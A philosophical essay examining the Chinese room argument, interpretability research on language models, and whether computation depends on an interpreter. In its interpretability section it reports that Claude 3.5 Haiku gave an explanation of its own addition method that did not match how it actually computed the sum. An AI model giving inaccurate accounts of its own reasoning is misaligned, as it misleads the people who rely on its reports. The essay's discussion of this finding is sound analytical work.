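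Given that definition, part of the conclusion is unsurprising, because a learner who sees only one side of a relation lacks the other. But their argument is easier to test than Searle's, because the octopus eventually fails to reply convincingly, whereas the man in the Chinese room never gives a wrong answer. Bender and Koller gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced useless replies. Present-day chatbots usually do much better. This doesn't refute the story, because the octopus had only two people's small talk to learn from, while the chatbots' training text includes plenty about bears. Still, their better replies suggest that the octopus is a poor model of a system that learns from a large part of everything people have written. Many current models also learn from images, so they are not limited to linguistic form.

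### Simulating a brain

According to the brain simulator reply, a computer that simulated every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would have to understand Chinese, because otherwise we would have to deny that the speaker does. Searle finds this an odd reply from supporters of strong AI, who had promised to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then imagines the man in the room operating water pipes instead of handling symbols. The man looks up which valves to open, and each connection between pipes corresponds to a connection between neurons. Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

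As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Searle has changed the basis of the argument. In the original case, he could report from his own experience that he didn't understand. Here he also has to rely on the intuition that plumbing doesn't understand anything.

A story about gradual replacement produces a different intuition. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one by one, and surgeons replace each with an artificial one that affects its neighbours exactly as the old one did. Otto's behaviour never changes. If he eventually stops understanding his own words, it is hard to say when this happens or how he could fail to notice. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn took Searle's view to imply that you would keep talking as before but "eventually stop meaning anything by it".

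This is a problem for anyone who insists that a mind requires living tissue. Searle can avoid it, because he accepts that other materials might produce a mind if they had the right causal powers. He could say that Otto's new neurons have those powers because they send real signals to a real body, while a program running in isolation lacks them.

Searle also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched, and a program that simulates digestion can't digest a pizza. But adding is different. If one computer simulates another adding 36 and 59, the answer is 95, and you can use it to pay a bill. Searle would say that the computer only produces numerals, which people then interpret. His warning doesn't settle whether a simulated thought would be a thought, because that depends on whether thinking is more like rain or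 more like adding.

To explain what computers lack, Searle argues that brains cause minds, and that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, finds "equal" ambiguous. If it means equally able to cause minds, the claim is trivial, and nobody can say that computers lack such powers without assuming that they can't cause minds. If it means equal in every respect, the claim doesn't follow. Atomic bombs cause death, but so can dynamite, which is much less powerful.

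### Other minds

You can't inspect anyone else's understanding directly, so you judge it by what people say and do. According to the other minds reply, anyone who accepts this evidence for people must also accept it for a computer that does equally well. Searle answers that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He says it can't be just a computation and its output, since those can exist without the mental state.

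The distinction is sound, but we still need to know when the evidence should stop convincing us. Searle admits that if a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing else about it, we would find it irresistible to suppose that it had a mind. He thinks we would abandon that belief if we discovered that a formal program explained its behaviour. Yet neuroscientists might one day explain all your behaviour by the effects of neurons on one another, without mentioning meaning, and you would still understand English. Searle would reply that neurons produce meaning and programs don't, but he can't use that to justify treating the two cases differently, because it is the conclusion he set out to prove.

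The problem is harder with aliens. If visitors with an unfamiliar biology learned English and told us about their journey, most people would conclude that they understood what they were saying without first examining their brains. Searle allows that such creatures might have minds, but he doesn't explain how we could find out which of their physical processes mattered for understanding.

### Can there be thought without experience?

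In his later work, Searle relied more openly on consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that he distinguishes two kinds of intentionality. A written sentence is about something only because people interpret it, so it has derived intentionality. Thoughts have intrinsic intentionality, which Searle identifies with *conscious* intentionality. On this view, a computer that lacks conscious experience can't understand anything, however well it is connected to the world.

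The British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had made a similar demand in a 1949 lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of ...". Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another man thinks is to *be* that machine or man. Instead of arguing about this, he said, people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He agreed that there is something mysterious about consciousness, but doubted that we need to solve the mystery before we can answer his question.

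Turing's reply is about how we can know whether something thinks, so it doesn't refute the claim that thinking consists partly of experience. To test that claim, we have to ask whether thinking without experience makes sense.

Parts of our mental life clearly don't require conscious experience. You still believe that Paris is the capital of France during dreamless sleep. People sometimes give up on a problem and the answer comes to them later, which suggests that some of the work went on without their awareness. Experience also seems to be the wrong test of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who hears the question "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers "12", but has the conscious experience of hearing "What is the sum of 10 and 14?". If her answers are always right and she can explain them, it is natural to say that she understood the question and also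 had a strange experience.

Searle can accept unconscious beliefs, because he requires only that a mental state could *become* conscious, and the sleeper can wake up and think about Paris. The examples therefore don't settle whether something that could never be conscious could think. That idea isn't obviously contradictory. We can describe a system that notices evidence, draws conclusions, plans and corrects its mistakes, and it still seems sensible to ask whether it feels anything. This is some reason to regard thought and experience as separate, although things we can describe separately may still depend on each other.

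If thinking does require consciousness, whether a computer could think depends on whether it could be conscious, and the Chinese room does little to settle that. Searle can tell by introspection only that he himself has no experience of understanding Chinese, not whether running the program has produced an experience that belongs to someone else.

### Looking inside language models

Schank's programmers wrote their restaurant script by hand, but nobody writes down what a language model learns, so researchers have to look for it. Asking the model doesn't help much, because it can give contradictory answers that both resemble things people have written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said yes when asked whether it understood English words, then said it lacked genuine comprehension when asked about Searle.

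Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a situation close to the octopus's in "Emergent World Representations" (2022). They trained a small language model on 20 million computer-generated games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over their opponent's discs. The model received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent. They then trained a second small network, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

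A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity to match a different position. Its predictions shifted to moves that were legal in the new position. The model had therefore learned to keep track of a board it had never received as input, and it used the tracked position to predict moves. Othello is an easy case because the list of moves completely determines the position, whereas ordinary text leaves out much about the world.

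In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", a study of a much larger system, the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single units in a network are hard to interpret because each takes part in many tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network that represented Haiku's activity as "features", each of which tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others, and checked the results by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

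The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model combined two facts rather than simply memorising that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". The model also used some of the same features when it gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

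The study's addition example was 36 + 59. One group of features computed the approximate total. Another detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, which gives a total ending in 5. Together they produced 95. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active in different kinds of text, including one in which the model had to predict the year of a journal volume from its number. So the model had learned arithmetic it could apply outside sums. But when the researchers asked how it had added the two numbers, it described the school method of carrying the 1. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and its explanation did not match what it had just done.

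People also give wrong accounts of how they do things, so a false explanation doesn't show that the model can't add. But it does show that the ability to explain a method, which we normally take as a sign of understanding in a student, is weaker evidence in a language model. The study's method is also limited, because the substitute network only approximates the original, and the researchers said they got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

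### Failures on long puzzles

In "The Illusion of Thinking" (June 2025), researchers at Apple used four puzzles to look for the limits of models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

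Models without the extra reasoning did as well or better on the easiest versions. The reasoning models did better on versions of medium difficulty, and all the models failed completely on the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached the point of failure, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Even when the researchers included the correct method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly, but it failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11.

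Critics soon found problems with the design. In the river puzzle, the player takes pairs of people across in a small boat under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted it as a failure when the models didn't solve it. The Tower of Hanoi can require a very long answer. If each move takes about ten word fragments, thirteen discs need more than 80,000, which is over the researchers' limit of 64,000. But this doesn't explain the failures at ten discs, which need only about 10,000. Alex Lawsen, one of the critics, reported that several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for fifteen discs. This suggests that they had the method but had trouble carrying it out over many steps.

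"Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors" (November 2025) supports this. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave the model the method and asked it for one move at a time, repeating each request until one answer had a clear lead. The result shows that a collapse on long puzzles can come from small errors that add up. The researchers had done the planning, though, so it doesn't show that the model could have organised the work itself.

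A person who understands the Tower of Hanoi would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, so we learn little about understanding from the long puzzles. It is more revealing that the model made 31 correct moves in one puzzle but failed within 11 in the other. This suggests that it depended heavily on having seen a puzzle before, whereas understanding usually carries over better to unfamiliar problems. These findings are also about models from early 2025, and later ones have solved open mathematical problems that nobody could have shown them how to solve.

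### What Searle could still deny

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that large language models fatally undermine the Chinese room. If this means that they perform too well for Searle to be right, it is mistaken, because he assumed perfect performance from the start. The evidence from inside the models is more relevant, because it can rule out particular explanations of what they do. The experiment with Dallas and Texas, for example, showed that the model did not just repeat a memorised sentence. If understanding something means having internal states that keep track of it, combine with other such states and guide what one says, we can test for understanding, and some models have some of it.

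Searle could accept all these findings and still deny that they have anything to do with meaning. A man with enough paper could do all of Claude's arithmetic by hand, including the part that the researchers label "Texas", without knowing that it concerned Texas. Searle would say that the label is only in the researchers' minds. The researchers can reply that replacing the "Texas" feature changes Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento, whatever anyone calls the feature. Searle can respond that this is still one formal state causing another.

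Here Searle has returned to the man in the room, so the systems reply applies again, because the understanding may belong to the whole system rather than to the man. No discovery about a program could persuade Searle, since he has already granted that the program could be anything we like. A discovery about brains might help his argument. He compares thinking to photosynthesis and milk production, where biologists can describe the chemistry that a simulation leaves out. For the comparison to work, someone would have to discover what neurons do, besides affecting one another and the body, that gives a thought its meaning.

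## Does a computer compute independently of its users?

When Searle says that the label "Texas" is only in the researchers' minds, he still grants that the machine is running a program. He withdrew even that in "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?", a 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association. Nothing in a machine's physics makes its states symbols, he argued, so it runs a program only relative to someone who treats them as symbols. This suggests a new argument:

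1. What a physical system computes depends on how someone interprets it.
2. What a person is thinking doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it.
3. So thinking is not computation.

The premise about people seems right. If you are thinking about lunch, I can't make it true that you are thinking about tax by interpreting your brain differently. And if every thought needed an interpreter, the interpreter's thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on forever. The premise about computing is doubtful.

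### One circuit, two logic gates

Engineers build computers from logic gates, small circuits that combine signals. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use the example of a gate with two input wires and one output wire. The output is high (5 volts) if both inputs are high, and otherwise it is low (0 volts). By the usual convention, high means 1, or "true", and low means 0, or "false", but we could equally well swap the labels:

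| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

A circuit that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high means 1. If high means 0, the same circuit outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate.

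Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, allows a separate convention for each input and for the output. This gives eight readings of a single device, half of them forms of AND and half forms of OR, some with an input reversed. The way the device is built doesn't determine which reading is correct either. The lamp with two switches in a row looks like an AND gate only if we take each switch to stand for "this switch is on" rather than "this switch is off".

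The same thing can happen with a circuit that adds. Suppose it adds two three-digit binary numbers and keeps only the last three digits of the result. Given 010 and 011, it produces 101, which means 2 + 3 = 5. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 on every wire, we read the same voltages as 101, 100 and 010, which are 5, 4 and 2. The circuit now follows the rule "add the numbers, then add 1". The sum 5 + 4 + 1 is 10, or 1010 in binary, and its last three digits are 010. The rule works for every pair of inputs, so we can't tell from the voltages alone whether the circuit is adding or doing something slightly different.

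### Rocks and walls

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that if we can choose labels freely, every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton that has no input or output. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows which. An open system is one that its surroundings affect, such as a rock in the sun.

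Suppose an automaton alternates between state A and state B, and we watch a rock for four minutes. The light and gravity that reach the rock keep changing, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let s1 be the set of exact states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on. If we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", the rock goes from A to B to A to B, as the automaton does. Putnam thought this was more than coincidence, because the laws of physics and the rock's surroundings led from each stage to the next. If we want an automaton that goes A, C, C, A instead, we can define A as "s1 or s4" and C as "s2 or s3", and the same rock implements that one during the same four minutes.

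Putnam added that a system with the right inputs and outputs would implement *every* automaton with those inputs and outputs. If so, two systems that behave alike could not differ in their functional organisation. Functionalism holds that this organisation determines mental states, so it "would imply behaviourism". Putnam was attacking his own earlier view, and Bishop and Nasuto say that nobody had done more to establish functionalism in the 1960s and 1970s.

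In 1990, Searle gave the example of the wall behind him, which he said contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. A big enough wall would implement any program, including any that the brain implements. If this is right, it is pointless to say that a machine thinks because it runs the right program, since such a wall runs that program too.

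### What Chalmers and Piccinini rule out

Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that a program specifies what a machine would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does. In an example from Campero and colleagues, a device doesn't multiply just because we can read one of its runs as 3 × 3 = 9. It also has to give the right answers to other multiplication problems. Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did. If a cloud had passed over in the second minute, the rock might have been in a state outside s2, and the definitions don't determine whether that state would have counted as B or what should have followed it.

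This requirement isn't enough, because we can also make up definitions for things that might have happened. Chalmers showed that a rock with a clock and a dial attached would meet the requirement for any automaton without input. He therefore considered automata whose states have parts, as the state of a computer's memory does. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate part for each part of the automaton's state, and these parts must affect one another as the program specifies. Searle's wall has plenty of molecules, but we have no reason to think it has parts related in this way.

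Chalmers's reply rules out the rocks and walls but not the relabelled gate. The gate behaves correctly in all four rows of the table under either labelling, so it meets the requirement about what would happen with other inputs. The same is true of the adding circuit. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude his wall, but he thought this made no difference because the symbols would still exist only for an observer.

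On Piccinini's account, a system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of processing digits by a rule, where digits are states that its parts respond to differently. A rock has no such function. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, explain that Piccinini regards the names "0" and "1" as arbitrary, but not the grouping of physical states into digits. If a gate responds the same way to 4.9 and 5.1 volts, the two voltages are the same digit for that gate, whatever anyone calls it.

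On this account, the gate's computation is to produce a high output when both inputs are high and a low one otherwise. "AND" and "OR" are two descriptions of that one operation. This removes the relabelling problem, because the labels are no longer part of the computation. Ma and Kanai compare relabelling to swapping the axes of a graph, which doesn't change the angles of a triangle drawn on it. In this sense, a computer computes independently of its users. But nothing in the computation then determines which set of numbers the adding circuit's states stand for.

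The philosopher Oron Shagrir described a harder case in 2001, which involves grouping states as well as naming them. In it, a gate has three voltage ranges: low, middle and high. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case. It is an AND gate if we group low and middle as 0 and call high 1, but an OR gate if we call low 0 and group middle and high as 1.

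This supports Bishop and Nasuto's argument that physical facts never fully determine which states to group together, even when we add facts about what a mechanism evolved to do. Ma and Kanai reply that a grouping, unlike a name, can be wrong, because it predicts what will happen if someone changes the system. In Shagrir's case both groupings predict correctly, so this test can't show which one is right. But I don't think it has to, because both are incomplete descriptions of a single three-way pattern that doesn't depend on us. Similarly, a heart can be both a pump and a gland regardless of who describes it. If the next component responds only to high voltages, we also have a physical reason to prefer the AND grouping for that machine.

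### What number is the computer thinking of?

Stoica concludes that a computer cannot have unambiguous thoughts, "not even about a number". He explicitly sets aside feelings and conscious experience. When our adding circuit produces high, low, high, he thinks there is no answer to whether it is thinking of 5 or 2. If thinking were computation, a computer would therefore, in his view, have many conflicting thoughts at once. He also offers a probabilistic argument that human minds are not ambiguous in this way.

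He goes well beyond swapping labels, arguing that a machine's internal structure is also irrelevant to what it computes, because universal machines with very different structures can simulate one another. He therefore accepts any convention that gives consistent results, and claims that a computer working on one input simultaneously computes the results for all possible inputs. He has written a program that decodes the result for one input into the results for the others.

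Decoding a computer's output can involve a lot of unnoticed computation. I can turn the answer to 2 + 3 into the answer to 4 + 3 by adding 2, but then I have done part of the second sum myself. Machines that reach the same results may also take different steps, so someone who thinks the steps matter can deny that internal structure is irrelevant.

These replies don't rule out either reading of the adding circuit, but the same problem arises for brains. A neuron that fires only when two others fire is an AND gate if firing means "true" and an OR gate if firing means "false". Yet you can think of 5 without also thinking of 2, so something other than the labels we give your neurons must determine which number you have in mind. It presumably involves what you do when you count things.

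A computer could have connections like these too. Suppose the circuit is inside a robot, and its wires go high, low, high whenever the camera shows five apples, which makes the arm lay out five plates. It is better to read this state as 5 than as 2. If it meant 2, the robot would be miscounting every time and always laying out the wrong number of plates, which would just happen to match the number of apples. The better reading doesn't depend on a user, because nobody's convention determines how many apples there are. Stoica says that one computation seems objective only because we anchor it in the user interface, but the robot's states are anchored in apples and plates.

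So the relabelled gate shows that the pattern of switching inside a machine doesn't by itself determine what the machine's states are about. Computationalists who think it determines the whole content of every thought are mistaken, at least if thoughts about numbers are typical. But a digital computer with suitable connections to the world could still think about the number five.

Bishop and Nasuto might say that the connections matter only because people have a use for them. They describe a chess program that could instead control a row of coloured lights in an art installation, and deny that there is any fact about what the program is doing apart from such uses. The program in the gallery isn't playing chess with anybody, but it still compares positions and selects the one with the highest score. If the artist changed the scores, different lights would come on.

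### Dancing with pixies

Bishop has long defended an argument called "Dancing with Pixies", which extends Putnam's proof to consciousness. Suppose running a certain program were enough for conscious experience. If every rock implements every program for a while, then every rock has that experience, and there are tiny minds, the "pixies", everywhere. Bishop finds this absurd, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for conscious experience.

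The argument is about consciousness, but Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, claims more broadly that AI machinery, considered as computation, "cannot understand anything at all".

Chalmers's requirements keep the argument from applying to a rock. Bishop replied in "Counterfactuals Cannot Count" (2002) with a thought experiment about a robot that runs a program for a fixed period, receiving inputs known in advance. Engineers remove, one at a time, the parts of the program that it won't use during that period. The robot still goes through the same states, so it would be strange if its experience gradually faded. But by the end it can only play out a fixed sequence, and Putnam's method can find such a sequence in a rock. Campero and colleagues report a related argument by the philosopher Colin Klein, that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking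 activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway.

This is a serious problem for the view that experience consists in running a program, but much less of a problem for the view that reasoning does. The broken calculator that always displays 144 gives the right answer to 12 × 12, but it isn't multiplying. Similarly, Bishop's robot stops reasoning once the engineers have removed its ability to respond to different evidence, even if the evidence never changes. What a system would have done with different inputs matters to whether it is thinking, whether or not it matters to what the system feels. The pixies argument therefore supports Bishop's wider claim about understanding only if understanding requires consciousness.

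### Does computation need a mapmaker?

Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation depends on someone who is already conscious. The fallacy in the title is mistaking an abstract description of a physical process for the process itself. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but says that his findings don't reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

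He accepts that a circuit can settle at a steady voltage without anyone's help, but argues that the voltage becomes a symbol only when someone assigns it to an item on a finite list, such as 0 or 1. He calls this person the "mapmaker" and argues that a mapmaker needs concepts, which come from conscious experience. He concludes that consciousness has to come before computation and can't be a product of it. To show that the circuit doesn't make the assignment itself, he describes a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. We could read the series as a melody, the same melody played backwards, or stock prices, and nothing in the device favours one reading.

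Ma and Kanai reply that a single series of states is a poor example of a computing mechanism, because in a real one, changing a state changes what happens later. Renaming the voltages doesn't change these effects, so the names can't be what produces them. Lerchner had tried to block this reply by arguing that picking out a physical state as a "readout" already turns it into a symbol. But unlike a name, a claim about what will happen if we raise a certain voltage can be false. We also need concepts to describe digestion, and animals digested food long before anyone described it. Ma and Kanai claim only that a machine's causal organisation doesn't depend on an observer, not that the right organisation would make the machine conscious.

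Lerchner is mainly concerned with consciousness, but he also says that thinking isn't the processing of empty symbols. For example, he says you can imagine a flying red whale because you combine concepts that you formed from experience. People may well imagine things this way. But to show that a computer can't think, he would have to show that nothing could have concepts without conscious experience, and the melody example is irrelevant to that.

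He also points out that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, whatever the voltage is supposed to mean. This is true, but neurons also fire for purely physical reasons. Lerchner answers that an experience is itself a physical state of a living body, so it can cause things. Even if he is right, he hasn't explained how the fact that a thought is about whales helps it cause anything.

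### Storms and calculations

Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, and others have given similar examples. Lerchner observes that a computer chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without producing a molecule of glucose. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, accept examples like these but point out that a simulated calculator really calculates. Similarly, digital currency is real currency, even though a digital tikka masala isn't a real tikka masala. A simulation keeps the pattern of a process but not its material, so it is the real thing only if the pattern is what matters. They conclude that Searle's comparison assumes an answer about consciousness instead of supporting one, and the same goes for thinking.

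A weather program involves both simulation and implementation. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats simulation as relative to an observer, and implementation as a relation between two systems. The program simulates a storm for a meteorologist who knows what its numbers represent. For someone who doesn't know, it may not simulate anything. But it carries out the same steps in either case, and those steps are as real as a pocket calculator's.

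Much of what we call thinking seems to be like calculation, in that simulating it is doing it. If a simulated chess player beats you, you have lost a game of chess. If a simulated planner guides a robot round a chair to the door, the robot gets to the door, and nobody has to interpret the plan for it to work. By contrast, a simulated thirsty animal isn't short of water. Lerchner uses mechanical hearts as a warning about simulation, because they pump blood but don't release the hormones that a living heart does. They do still pump blood, though, and a computer might likewise really plan and draw conclusions without doing everything else that a brain does.

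A real result doesn't by itself show that any thinking took place. If someone typed at random and happened to produce a valid proof, it would still be a proof, although nobody had reasoned their way to it. In a detailed simulation of a mathematician, however, each line would depend on earlier ones, and a change in the assumptions would lead to a different conclusion. Those relations between steps are a large part of reasoning, and the simulation preserves them, unlike the wetness of rain.

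Searle could object that the simulated lines mean nothing to the machine. That objection is about meaning, and comparing thinking to a storm does not strengthen it. Someone who thinks that every real thought has to be felt could still use the comparison, but they would have to show that feeling depends on the material of the brain, as wetness depends on water.
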